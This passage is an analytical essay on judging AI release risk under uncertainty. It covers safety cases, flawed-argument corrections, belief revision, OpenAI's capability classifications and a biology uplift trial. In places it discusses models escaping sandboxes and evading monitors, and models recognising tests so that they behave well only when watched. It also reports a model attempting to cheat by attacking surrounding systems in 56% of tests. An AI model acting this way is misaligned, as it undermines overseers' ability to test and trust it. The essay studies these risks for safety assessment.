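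The guidelines partly meet Feakins and colleagues' demand for an argument that begins during development. But The Indian Express notes that they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company. Feakins and colleagues had already criticised proposals for a separate safety case at each stage, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. For example, a case for training might assume that the model has no internet access, which would no longer be true once employees began using it for ordinary work.

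In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi is unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thinks they would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced "new processes such as safety cases" and required a safety review before a model could advance from research to internal use or from there to release. Only seven weeks earlier, OpenAI had described safety cases as an aspiration, so its safety cases may not meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

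OpenAI also reports that it learned from the Hugging Face incident not to rely on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) alone, and that it now uses several layers of protection so that others can prevent harm if one fails. But a model skilled enough to escape its sandbox may also be better than most at evading the monitor, so a safety case that relies on both needs evidence from tests in which a model tries to defeat them together.

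## Acting on assumptions that have not been tested

A developer usually has to decide on a release before anyone has tested every premise in her safety case. Her risk estimate will be right only if the argument behind it is right. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for the chance that the argument is wrong.

### When the argument behind a risk estimate may be flawed

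Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. (By "sound", Ord and colleagues mean free of serious flaws, so an argument that uses a slightly inaccurate theory can still count.) The overall probability of harm is:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

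If the report's argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is, the total probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

One in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess, since Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Even experts who know that the stakes are high make serious mistakes. In 1954, American physicists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

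The main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State might produce "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that could convert the planet into more of the same. An influential analysis put the probability below two in a billion per year of operation. But the analysis had about 30 steps, and a one in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere.

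The safety argument did turn out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural particle collisions had not destroyed the bodies we can observe. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on planets that have survived. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was no more dangerous than people had thought.

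People worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create dangerous black holes, and physicists gave three arguments that it was safe. The first was that the black holes would evaporate almost at once. The second was that any that lasted would keep their electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced equally dangerous ones on Earth. The third was that if they lasted and lost their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Together these are stronger than a single argument, because each later one covers the possibility that the earlier ones are wrong.

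Ord and colleagues still thought that the collider needed further analysis. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running it, then with 6.5 billion lives at stake, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%, and they saw no basis for assuming it was that low. The collider's years of safe operation since then don't settle whether they were right, because a disaster was very unlikely even on their figures and nobody would have survived to record one.

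*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one of the physicists behind the safety analysis spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. It also quotes the physicist Lisa Randall's remark, made in another context, that a prediction of low risk is meaningless if its assumptions are much more uncertain than that. "Meaningless" is too strong, because a safety argument with a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed still makes disaster almost 10,000 times less likely than it would be if we knew the argument had failed. But lowering the argument's calculated risk from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻⁴⁰ barely reduces the overall risk.

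In arguments about AI, both the chance of a flaw and the risk if there is one are likely to be larger. Suppose a developer calculates a 0.1% risk that releasing her model will cause serious harm. If her argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is, then:

P(harm) = 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 ≈ 0.006

The risk is about 0.6%, six times her original figure of 0.1%. Halving that original figure would lower the total only to 0.55%, whereas halving the chance that her argument is flawed would lower it to 0.35%. She might do better with a second argument for safety, provided it is as reliable as the first and its flaws are independent. The chance that both arguments are flawed would then be only 0.25%, and the total risk would be about 0.12%.

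The 5% should cover only flaws she has not already allowed for. If the 0.1% includes the chance that the model recognised that it was being tested, adding it to the 5% would count that chance twice.

As Ord and colleagues point out, the formula also lowers very high estimates. Suppose an argument like Yudkowsky and Soares's gives a 99% probability that superintelligence would kill everyone, but has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk is 30%. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10, or about 92%. This raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 8%, but a 92% chance of extinction is still reason enough not to build superintelligence. The total would stay above 95% only if the chance of a flaw were below 6%, which is hard to justify for an argument about machines that nobody has built.

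The formula has no predictable effect on a moderate estimate, such as Carlsmith's original 5%, because the true risk might be higher or lower if his argument is flawed.

Ord and colleagues accept that their own argument might also be flawed. But even with a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value, the report's risk estimate of one in a billion would still rise to about one in ten million.

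### The dispute over giving numbers

The 5% and 10% in the AI example are guesses. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on such numbers. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past events similar to human extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts by extrapolating from thousands of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop.

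That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median experienced forecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave close to zero. The participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

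We also can't pick out the best forecasters by their records. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would greatly exaggerate one-in-a-million risks, but a common scoring method would need about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who already fear AI are more likely to join the groups that make these forecasts.

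*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the engineers who warned of danger before the space shuttle Challenger's fatal launch in 1986 had no large statistical trials to draw on either. Officials still had to choose whether to launch or postpone. It argues that because doing nothing is also a choice, people in that position have to work with rough and disputed probabilities.

A decision implies something about probabilities, but often not much. If release makes sense only when the risk is below 10%, a developer who releases her model is acting as if the risk is below 10%. Her decision doesn't reveal whether she thinks it is 9% or 0.01%. So the reply shows that we cannot avoid taking a position on the risk, but not that anyone's exact figure deserves trust.

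Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of this, since they don't object to companies using forecasts privately. They are concerned about governments restricting people's freedom on the basis of an estimate that nobody can justify to the people affected. That is a good reason to demand the reasoning behind an estimate and to ignore surveys that report only an average.

Their own advice is harder to defend. They want governments to choose policies that are helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. That standard would rule out buying fire insurance, which is a waste of money if the risk of fire is negligible. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but this is a claim about the probability of an unprecedented event. If such claims are too unreliable to justify restrictions, they can't justify confidence that restrictions would backfire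 either.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote that a forecaster's true belief tends to be a wide range. Some philosophers represent such a belief by a set of probabilities, called an imprecise credence. This is one response to Grossi's distinction between risk and uncertainty, since it lets people express how little they know while still using numbers.

In the section on Bayesian inference, plausible inputs gave the developer a credence in X from about 1% to 12%. That section treated 4.1% as her best estimate and the range as a measure of how far off it might be. If her credence is imprecise, she has no best estimate, and her credence is the whole range.

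If every figure in the range supports the same decision, people can make that decision without choosing among the figures. Both medians in the forecasting tournament were above 0.1%, so people who accept either one can agree on a precaution that is worth taking at any risk above 0.1%. But if the developer should release only when her credence in X is below 10%, some of the figures between 1% and 12% support release and others don't, so she needs a further rule to decide.

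One cautious rule is to judge each option by the least favourable figure in the range. The developer would then use 12% and hold the model back. But this rule can make people turn down a guaranteed profit. Suppose somebody offers her a bet that costs $5 and pays $100 if the model has X. Its chance of paying could be as low as 1%, so she refuses. She also refuses a bet that costs $90 and pays $100 if the model lacks X, because its chance of paying could be as low as 88%. Together the bets cost $95 and pay $100 whether or not the model has X, so by judging them separately she has given up a sure $5.

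A very wide range can also make learning impossible. If the developer starts with every probability between 0 and 1, the failed tests lower each one, but together they still fill the whole range, however many tests the model fails. To learn from evidence, she has to exclude some extreme starting points, and she must justify that choice just as she would have to justify a single prior. Ranges are therefore most useful when they are narrow enough to settle some decisions but wide enough to reflect her uncertainty.

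### How much risk is acceptable

In a comment on Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who models AI risk recommends that people first work out which probabilities of catastrophe would change their decisions. The researcher argues that people care about the probability mainly because it affects how much they would give up to prevent a catastrophe.

Suppose that harm from X would cost ten times what the release gains, and that the developer receives the gain whether or not the harm occurs. If the probability of harm is p, the value of release, measured in units of that gain, is:

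1 − 10p

This is positive only if p is below 10%. Suppose the harm in the release example is that the model has X. After the original tests, the developer's credence in X is 4.1%, so the release passes. Her credence rises to 17.6% once she thinks a capable model had an even chance of recognising the tests, and the release fails. After the engineer's discovery about the log, her credence falls to 7.2%, and the release passes again.

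But premise 3 might also fail, for instance if users retrained the model. If we count that as harm too, the probability of harm rises from 7.2% to 11.8%, and release is no longer worthwhile. The company applies the same ten-to-one rule to both dangers when it requires a 0.90 credence that release is acceptable.

Holding the model back is not the only alternative. Suppose safeguards would use up a fifth of the gain and prevent 80% of the expected harm. Release with safeguards is then worth 0.8 − 2p:

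| Credence in X | Value of release without safeguards | Value of release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| 7.2% | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| 17.6% | −0.76 | 0.45 |

The safeguards are worth adding whenever the credence in X is above 2.5%. So a developer who thinks X is improbable, and would be right to release the model even without safeguards, may still have good reason to add them.

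All of this depends on the ratio of harm to gain being ten to one. If the harm would be 200 times as large as the gain, the limit is 0.5%. The developer who calculated a risk of 0.1% would release her model, but she should not if allowing for a possible flaw in her argument raises the risk to 0.6%. A company may also get the ratio wrong by counting only its own losses, since much of the harm from a cyberattack would fall on other people.

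For the worst harms, the limit may be so low that almost any action seems too risky. In the extreme case, which philosophers call "Pascal's mugging", a stranger demands your wallet and threatens a harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that AI is different because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that those probabilities are the problem. When billions of lives are at stake, even an unsupported 1% can seem to justify stopping AI development.

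Ord and colleagues consider a similar objection, that their method would forbid even dropping a pencil because nobody can prove it won't end the world. They answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. With powerful AI, the risks may not cancel, because people have described how it could cause a catastrophe. But delay also has risks, and a fair comparison has to include them.

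### Who bears the burden of proof

The side that bears the burden of proof loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If the harm would be ten times as large as the gain, the developer bears the burden, because she has to be more than 90% sure that the model is harmless. If the harm would be only one and a half times as large, she could release the model unless its probability of being harmful was at least two-thirds, so the burden would fall on a critic. A burden of proof can settle a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. For example, a developer who holds a model back because there is a 17.6% chance that it has X still thinks it probably lacks X.

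Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want governments to restrict AI, because restrictions limit freedom. But developers control most of the evidence about their models. If regulators had to prove that a model was dangerous before requiring safeguards, a developer could avoid the requirement by testing less. It therefore seems reasonable to make the developer show that a model is safe enough, as long as a harmless model could meet the standard.

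OpenAI has accepted a burden of this kind for its own models. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. It defines High capabilities as those that could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical capabilities as those that could open up new routes. The framework requires adequate safeguards before release for models that reach High, and also during development for models that reach Critical. A group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership decides.

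In practice, OpenAI has often treated a capability as present until it could rule it out:

| Date | Model | Area | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (thinking version) | Biology and chemistry | Treated as High | Precaution, without definitive evidence |
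| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Cybersecurity | Below High | Evaluations, though OpenAI expected later models to reach High soon |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Cybersecurity | Treated as High | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra, in development | Cybersecurity | Possibly Critical | OpenAI could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Cybersecurity | Critical | Astra found and exploited unknown flaws in well-protected software |

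OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledges that the company lacked definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI researcher said it would still have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without strong safeguards (Fortune, 2025). This is consistent with the calculation above, in which safeguards are worth adding at a much lower probability than would rule out release.

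OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains how "cannot rule out" works in cybersecurity. OpenAI uses three evaluations: professional hacking challenges, attacks on known weaknesses in web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. It regards passing all three as necessary for a High rating, so a model that fails one is not rated High. This argument has the same form as the one in the release example. GPT-5.2-Codex did not qualify because it was not consistent enough.

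GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. Passing didn't show that the model was High, because real targets are harder than the tests. For example, the simulated network had no defenders trying to stop the attack. But OpenAI could no longer argue that the model was not High, so it activated the safeguards.

As with premise 2, the weak point is the claim that a High model would have to pass the tests. The ease of the tests, which OpenAI notes, explains why passing them is not enough, but it doesn't show that a capable model could never fail. OpenAI does guard against one cause of misleading failures. When it judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, it counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that a model doesn't seem incapable merely because it declined.

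No set of tests can reduce the probability of a hidden capability to zero, so the rule of treating a capability as present until somebody rules it out would, taken literally, apply to every model. A developer has to decide in advance how low the probability must be for the capability to count as ruled out. The rule is easiest to defend when the precautions it triggers are a small burden compared with the harm the capability could cause.

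By August 2026, the precautions were limiting OpenAI's work and adding to its computing load. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it was pausing internal work with Astra wherever that work did not meet stricter security requirements, because it could not rule out that the model had Critical capability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

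Three and a half weeks later, OpenAI had direct evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control. These successes are much stronger evidence than a failure to rule out the capability. The Critical threshold refers to *many* well-protected systems, so OpenAI still had to generalise from a few. If that generalisation were wrong, it would lead to too much caution rather than too little.

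Because an inability argument was ruled out, the case for releasing Astra rested on premises such as the model refusing harmful requests and staying within its instructions. When OpenAI tested attempts to get round the models' safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 56% of tests and Astra in none. The cheating result is encouraging, but it has the same weakness as the developer's tests for X, because a model that recognised the opportunity as a test would also not cheat.

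OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and released the model on 3 September, with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). It expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work at first, including work by people defending their own systems. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model released to vetted customers in November, also received a Critical rating, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

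### Which assumption to test first

A developer with several untested assumptions has to choose where to begin. Suppose she has no prior for X and works only from her three premises, using the product of their credences, 0.846, as a rough estimate that release is acceptable. Making one premise certain would change the product as follows:

| Premise made certain | Product |
|---|---|
| 1. The model failed every task. | 0.855 |
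| 2. A model with X would have passed at least one task. | 0.941 |
| 3. A model without X is safe to release, as far as X is concerned. | 0.891 |

Premise 2 is the first to check, because it is the least certain and the only one whose confirmation could raise the product above the company's requirement of 0.90. Checking only the record of the test might be easy, but the developer would not release the model whatever she found.

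But it could matter in combination with another test. If she makes premises 1 and 3 both certain, the product is exactly 0.90, which is just enough. Ranking assumptions by the value of testing each one alone can therefore miss a pair that is worth testing together.

The table is also based on the assumption that testing can make a premise certain, which is rarely true. Suppose that months of work on better tests would raise premise 2 only from 0.90 to 0.93, while a ban on retraining the model would raise premise 3 from 0.95 to 0.99. The better tests would give a product of 0.875 and the ban would give 0.882, so the ban is slightly better. Doing both would give 0.911. Before choosing, the developer should ask how far each option could realistically move her credence, and how much time and effort it would take.

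A test can also give an unwelcome result. By her own figures, there is a 10% chance that premise 2 is false, and discovering this would remove her main reason for thinking that the model lacks X. But she needs to know before release if the premise is false, so this is no reason to avoid the test. We can calculate the value of finding out whether the model has X, using the ten-to-one ratio and again treating possession of X as the harm. At a credence in X of 17.6%, she would not release the model without a test, so she would gain nothing. A perfect test for X would let her release it in the 82.4% of cases where it is harmless, so the test is worth up to 0.82 of the gain from release. At 4.1%, she would release the model anyway, and the same test is worth only about 0.37 of that gain, from the harm it would prevent.

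Some assumptions cannot be tested directly before anyone acts on them. For example, nobody can stage a catastrophe to find out whether people would regain control afterwards. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether the theory behind such an assumption predicts smaller, more common accidents, and comparing those predictions with what happens. A developer who claims that her monitoring would catch a major attack within a day can at least find out how long it took to catch minor ones.

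## Revising conclusions as premises are tested

Suppose the developer releases her model, and a month later somebody uses it to break into a company's network. Investigators conclude that the risk was unacceptable all along. Her conclusion was false. Because her argument was valid, at least one premise must be false, but logic does not determine which.

### Choosing which premise to give up

The best-known theory of this problem is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It grew partly out of a question about repealing laws. If a legislature wants to repeal a rule that follows from several others, it also has to repeal at least one of them, or the rule will still follow.

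AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of claims that includes everything the claims entail. She can change the set in three ways:

- Expansion: she adds a claim and whatever follows from it.
- Contraction: she gives up a claim, along with enough others that it no longer follows.
- Revision: she adds a claim that may contradict her beliefs, and gives up enough of them to stay consistent.

Revision combines the other two operations. If K is her set of beliefs and p is the new claim, then:

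K revised by p = (K contracted by not-p), expanded by p

The developer therefore gives up the claim that the release was safe before accepting that it was dangerous. The three premises together entail that it was safe, so she can't keep all three, but she can keep any two. If she prefers one pair, she keeps it. If she can't decide whether to give up premise 2 or premise 3, under AGM she can keep premise 1 and the claim that at least one of the other two is true.

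Under AGM, she must give up no more than she has to. Her ranking of her beliefs must meet certain conditions, but she has to supply the ranking herself. She must also accept any new claim she revises by. That is reasonable for a confirmed break-in but not for a rumour of one, so some later theories let people reject new information.

Another AGM rule, called recovery, is more doubtful. It requires that if you give up a claim and later accept it again, you get back everything you believed before. In a counterexample by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, you read in a book that Cleopatra had a son, so you also believe that she had a child. You learn that the book is a novel and give up both beliefs. Then a historian tells you that Cleopatra did have a child. By the recovery rule, you should believe again that she had a son, although your only reason for thinking so was the novel.

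A developer who records only her conclusions could make the same mistake. If she discards a faulty log and a better one later shows that the model broke into some network, she still shouldn't believe the faulty log's details about which network it was. She can avoid the mistake by recording the evidence for each claim, as in a safety case.

### Ranking the premises by probability

The developer can use her credences to rank the premises. If they were independent, the probability that at least one of them is false would be 1 − 0.846, or 0.154. Her credence that premise 2 is false was 0.10, so:

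P(premise 2 is false | at least one premise is false) = 0.10 / 0.154 ≈ 0.65

The same calculation gives 0.33 for premise 3 and 0.07 for premise 1. The three probabilities add up to slightly more than 1 because independent premises can be false together. If a model without X never passes a task, no two premises can be false together, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.31 and 0.06, which leaves their order unchanged.

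Premise 2, that a model with X would have passed at least one task, is therefore the most likely to be false. But if the developer dropped it and kept the other two, she would be wrong more than a third of the time. She would do better to treat premises 2 and 3 as doubtful until she knows more about the break-in.

The details of the break-in could easily change the ranking. If the attacker used the model without retraining it or giving it new tools, the model must already have had X, so the false premise is 1 or 2. The probability that it is premise 2 rises to 0.10/0.11, or 0.91. If the attacker instead retrained the model, and retraining is ten times as probable when premise 3 is the false one as when premise 1 or 2 is, the probability that premise 3 is false rises from 0.31 to 0.82. So an incident report that records only that a model caused harm omits the details its developer most needs,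 such as whether the attacker retrained the model.

### Jeffrey's rule and undercutting defeaters

People often come to doubt a premise without anybody refuting it. Suppose an auditor finds problems with the scoring script, and the developer's credence that the model failed every task falls from 0.99 to 0.80. She has not become certain of anything about the result, so she needs Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. If E is "the model failed every task" and q is her new credence in E, then:

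New P(X) = P(X | E) × q + P(X | not E) × (1 − q)

In the original calculation, P(X | E) was 0.041. P(X | not E) is 1, because only a model with X could pass a task. With q at 0.99, her credence in X is 5.1%. With q at 0.80, it is:

0.041 × 0.80 + 1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.233

Her credence in X has more than quadrupled, to 23.3%, even though she still thinks the model probably failed every task. Nearly all the increase comes from the possibility that it passed one.

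If the record turned out to be worthless, her credence in E should go back to 0.73, the probability she gave it before the test. Under the rule, her credence in X then returns to her prior of 30%. To lower her credence in E below 0.73, she would need evidence that the model had passed a task.

Jeffrey's rule takes the new credence of 0.80 as given, so it does not determine how far the auditor's findings should move the developer. The findings reduced her odds from 99 to 4, a factor of about 25. A colleague who began with a credence of 0.90 in the test result, or odds of 9, should reduce his odds by the same factor, which gives him a credence of 0.27 rather than 0.80. Auditors can help by reporting the strength of their evidence as well as their confidence in the result.

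The rule also requires that P(X | E) and P(X | not E) stay the same. They do when the developer finds problems with the scoring script, which affect how sure she is that the model failed, but not what its failure would show about X. An undercutting defeater, however, changes P(X | E). Suppose she learns that a model with X would have had an even chance of recognising the tests. She is still 99% sure that the model failed every task, so if she used the old value of P(X | E), her credence in X would stay at 5.1%. But P(X | E) has risen to 0.176, so her credence should be about 18.5%.

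She can fix this by dividing E into two possibilities, that the model failed after recognising the tests and that it failed without recognising them. As the section on Bayesian inference showed, her credence in X is 27.8% in one case and 4.1% in the other, if models with and without X are equally likely to recognise the tests. If a review of the transcripts leaves her 60% sure that the model recognised them, and she is certain of the record, Jeffrey's rule gives:

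0.278 × 0.60 + 0.041 × 0.40 ≈ 0.183

This works only for defeaters she has already thought of.

### Evidence that people can see coming

Now suppose that the review of the transcripts is due next week. The developer thinks there is a 40% chance that it will show that the model recognised the tests, and a 60% chance that it will show that it didn't. Her credence in X today should already be the average of the two possible results:

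0.278 × 0.40 + 0.041 × 0.60 ≈ 0.136

Yudkowsky calls this requirement conservation of expected evidence. She can still predict which way her credence will move. It will probably fall from 13.6% to 4.1%, but the less likely rise would be larger, so on average she expects no change. If she reported 4.1% today because nobody had found a problem yet, her figure would be lower than the 13.6% she expects, on average, to hold later.

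Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, argues that people often make this mistake about AI. They see an impressive new model and become much more worried, even though they had expected models to improve. In one example, someone is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". She would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her credence in catastrophe should be 42% now. But the future model feels abstract, so she may imagine that seeing it would raise her estimate only to 20%, and therefore report 18% now.

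She could lose money this way. Believing that she would be at 20%, she might agree now to sell a $100 bet on catastrophe for $30 if GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart. When it does, she would think that the bet was worth $50. (Collecting the winnings would, of course, be difficult.)

Conservation of expected evidence also limits how likely a large increase can be. Suppose your credence is c, and you assign probability r to its later being at least x times as high. Those cases contribute at least r × x × c to the average of your future credences, which has to equal c, so r can't be more than 1/x. This means you can consistently assign at most a 50% chance to your credence doubling, and at most a 10% chance to its rising tenfold.

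This condition is demanding for very low credences. Carlsmith applies it to a one in five million credence in catastrophe, a figure he attributes to Thorstad. Anyone with that credence must be at least 99.99% sure that no evidence will ever raise it to 0.2%. Thorstad has since called the figure too generous and doubts that such estimates make sense. The condition also limits pessimists, since someone who is 99.99% sure of catastrophe must think there is at most a 1% chance that her credence will ever drop to 99%.

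People who think catastrophe is unlikely can still reasonably expect to become more worried for a while. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign telling you so after a mile. You will probably see no sign, which will raise your risk to 10%. Similarly, on Carlsmith's 2021 figures, the arrival of APS systems would by itself raise the risk of catastrophe from about 5% to 8%.

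But Carlsmith more than doubled his estimate soon after publishing it. By the rule above, he should have thought in 2021 that his estimate was less than 50% likely ever to rise that much. He doubts that the new evidence was strong enough to justify the change, and thinks his original 5% was probably too low. When he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to put the risk above 8%.

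He recommends saying "oops" in such cases, instead of holding the new estimate down to make the old one look reasonable. This is good advice, because the limit on large increases applies to learning from evidence, not to correcting a mistaken starting credence. A change of mind can therefore come from surprising evidence or from an earlier error, and someone who can't name the evidence should suspect the error.

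It makes sense to adopt a credence you expect to hold later only if you expect it to be reasonable. Carlsmith points out that someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but that is no reason for her to think so now. He generally trusts his future self more about AI, because his future self will have seen more of it. Readers who expect to be swept up in the excitement or panic around a new model may have less reason to trust their future selves.

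Mood can also move an estimate. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculates that a Bayesian at 20% has at most a 2/3 chance of rising to 30%, and then at most a 7/8 chance of falling back, so ten full swings have a probability below half a percent. Carlsmith's estimate varied between 1% and 10%, and by the same reasoning even one rise from 1% to 10% should have had at most a one in ten chance. Grace suggests that people can keep only some of the relevant considerations in mind at once. If so, the swings reflect which considerations someone has just been thinking about, and an average over many days is probably a better estimate than any single day's.

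### A trial of AI help in a biology laboratory

The claim that language models help novices with laboratory biology has been tested more directly than most premises about AI risk. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading language models. Participants spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The models' safety classifiers, which would normally block dangerous requests, were switched off.

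Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The group with language models did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, and usually got further through each task before stopping. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

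A reader who wants to revise a credence needs to know how probable this result would be under different hypotheses. The interval gives a rough answer if we treat it as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 1.4:

| Hypotheses compared | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| No effect, against doubling the chance of success | 1.07 to 1 |
| No effect, against quadrupling it | 116 to 1 |
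| Doubling it, against quadrupling it | 108 to 1 |

The trial hardly distinguishes no effect from doubling, because its result, 1.4, is almost as far from 1 as from 2 in proportional terms (factors of 1.4 and 1.43). Quadrupling is much further away. Someone who began with equal credence in the three hypotheses would end with about 51% in no effect, 48% in doubling and less than 1% in quadrupling.

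This approximation treats the interval as pure evidence, but the interval comes from a Bayesian model that already includes prior assumptions, so readers who add their own count priors twice. The ratios are also sensitive to small choices. Centring the curve on the more exact estimate of 1.42 would slightly favour doubling over no effect, and bring the ratios against quadrupling just below 100. The planned comparison, completion of all three core tasks, gives about 3 to 1 for no effect over doubling and 32 to 1 for no effect over quadrupling. All of these calculations count heavily against a very large effect but leave a moderate one possible.

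It would be a mistake to report the trial as showing that language models give novices no help. Because so few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues calculate that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In the release example's terms, the trial's sensitivity was low, so a negative result is weak evidence. (The odds of success and the chance of success are nearly the same when success is this rare.)

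The trial's models are also more than a year old. Suppose there is an even chance that today's models help novices about as much as those did, and that otherwise the trial has no bearing on them. The likelihood ratio against today's models quadrupling a novice's chances then falls from 116 to about 2. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. People who relied on the premise that language models multiply a novice's chances several times should have revised it for the models of mid-2025, but the trial is much weaker evidence about later models.

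The trial doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to treat its models' biology capabilities as High that summer, because OpenAI made that decision before anyone had these results.

### Forecasts and premises that went out of date

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the people using the internet alone in Hong and colleagues' study would complete the core tasks, and 27% of those with language models. That would have been about 9 and 21 people, but only 5 and 4 completed them. The forecasters overestimated both how easy the work was for novices and how much the models would help.

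A valid argument from a false premise can also produce a wrong forecast. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay recalls an argument from around 2018 to 2021. OpenAI had reported that the computing power used to train the largest models was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025. Nobody could sustain that, so progress would stall unless human-level AI arrived first. But according to the commenter, the true doubling time was six to ten months, so the trend could continue for much longer, which removed this reason to expect a stall.

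In cybersecurity, a premise can go out of date within months. Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that success rates on a set of hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. The premise that OpenAI's best model fails most of these challenges was therefore true in August but false by November, though nobody had found an error in the August tests.

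In 1991 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon distinguished this kind of change, which they called updating, from the revision that AGM describes. We revise beliefs when we learn that we were wrong about a world that has stayed the same, and update them when we learn that the world has changed. The distinction affects what else we should reconsider. If the August tests had been faulty, every other conclusion from them would be in doubt. Since the models improved instead, those conclusions may still be right about the August model.

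A premise such as "our models cannot do this" should therefore specify the model and the date, and the safety case should include a date for retesting it. If success rates can rise by 49 percentage points in three months, an annual test would leave the premise unsupported for most of the year.

The biology forecasters overestimated AI's effect, so these cases don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI. It is better to correct forecasts separately for each kind of task, because a forecaster's record on computer tasks may be a poor guide to her accuracy about hands-on work.

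### Measuring whether models recognise tests

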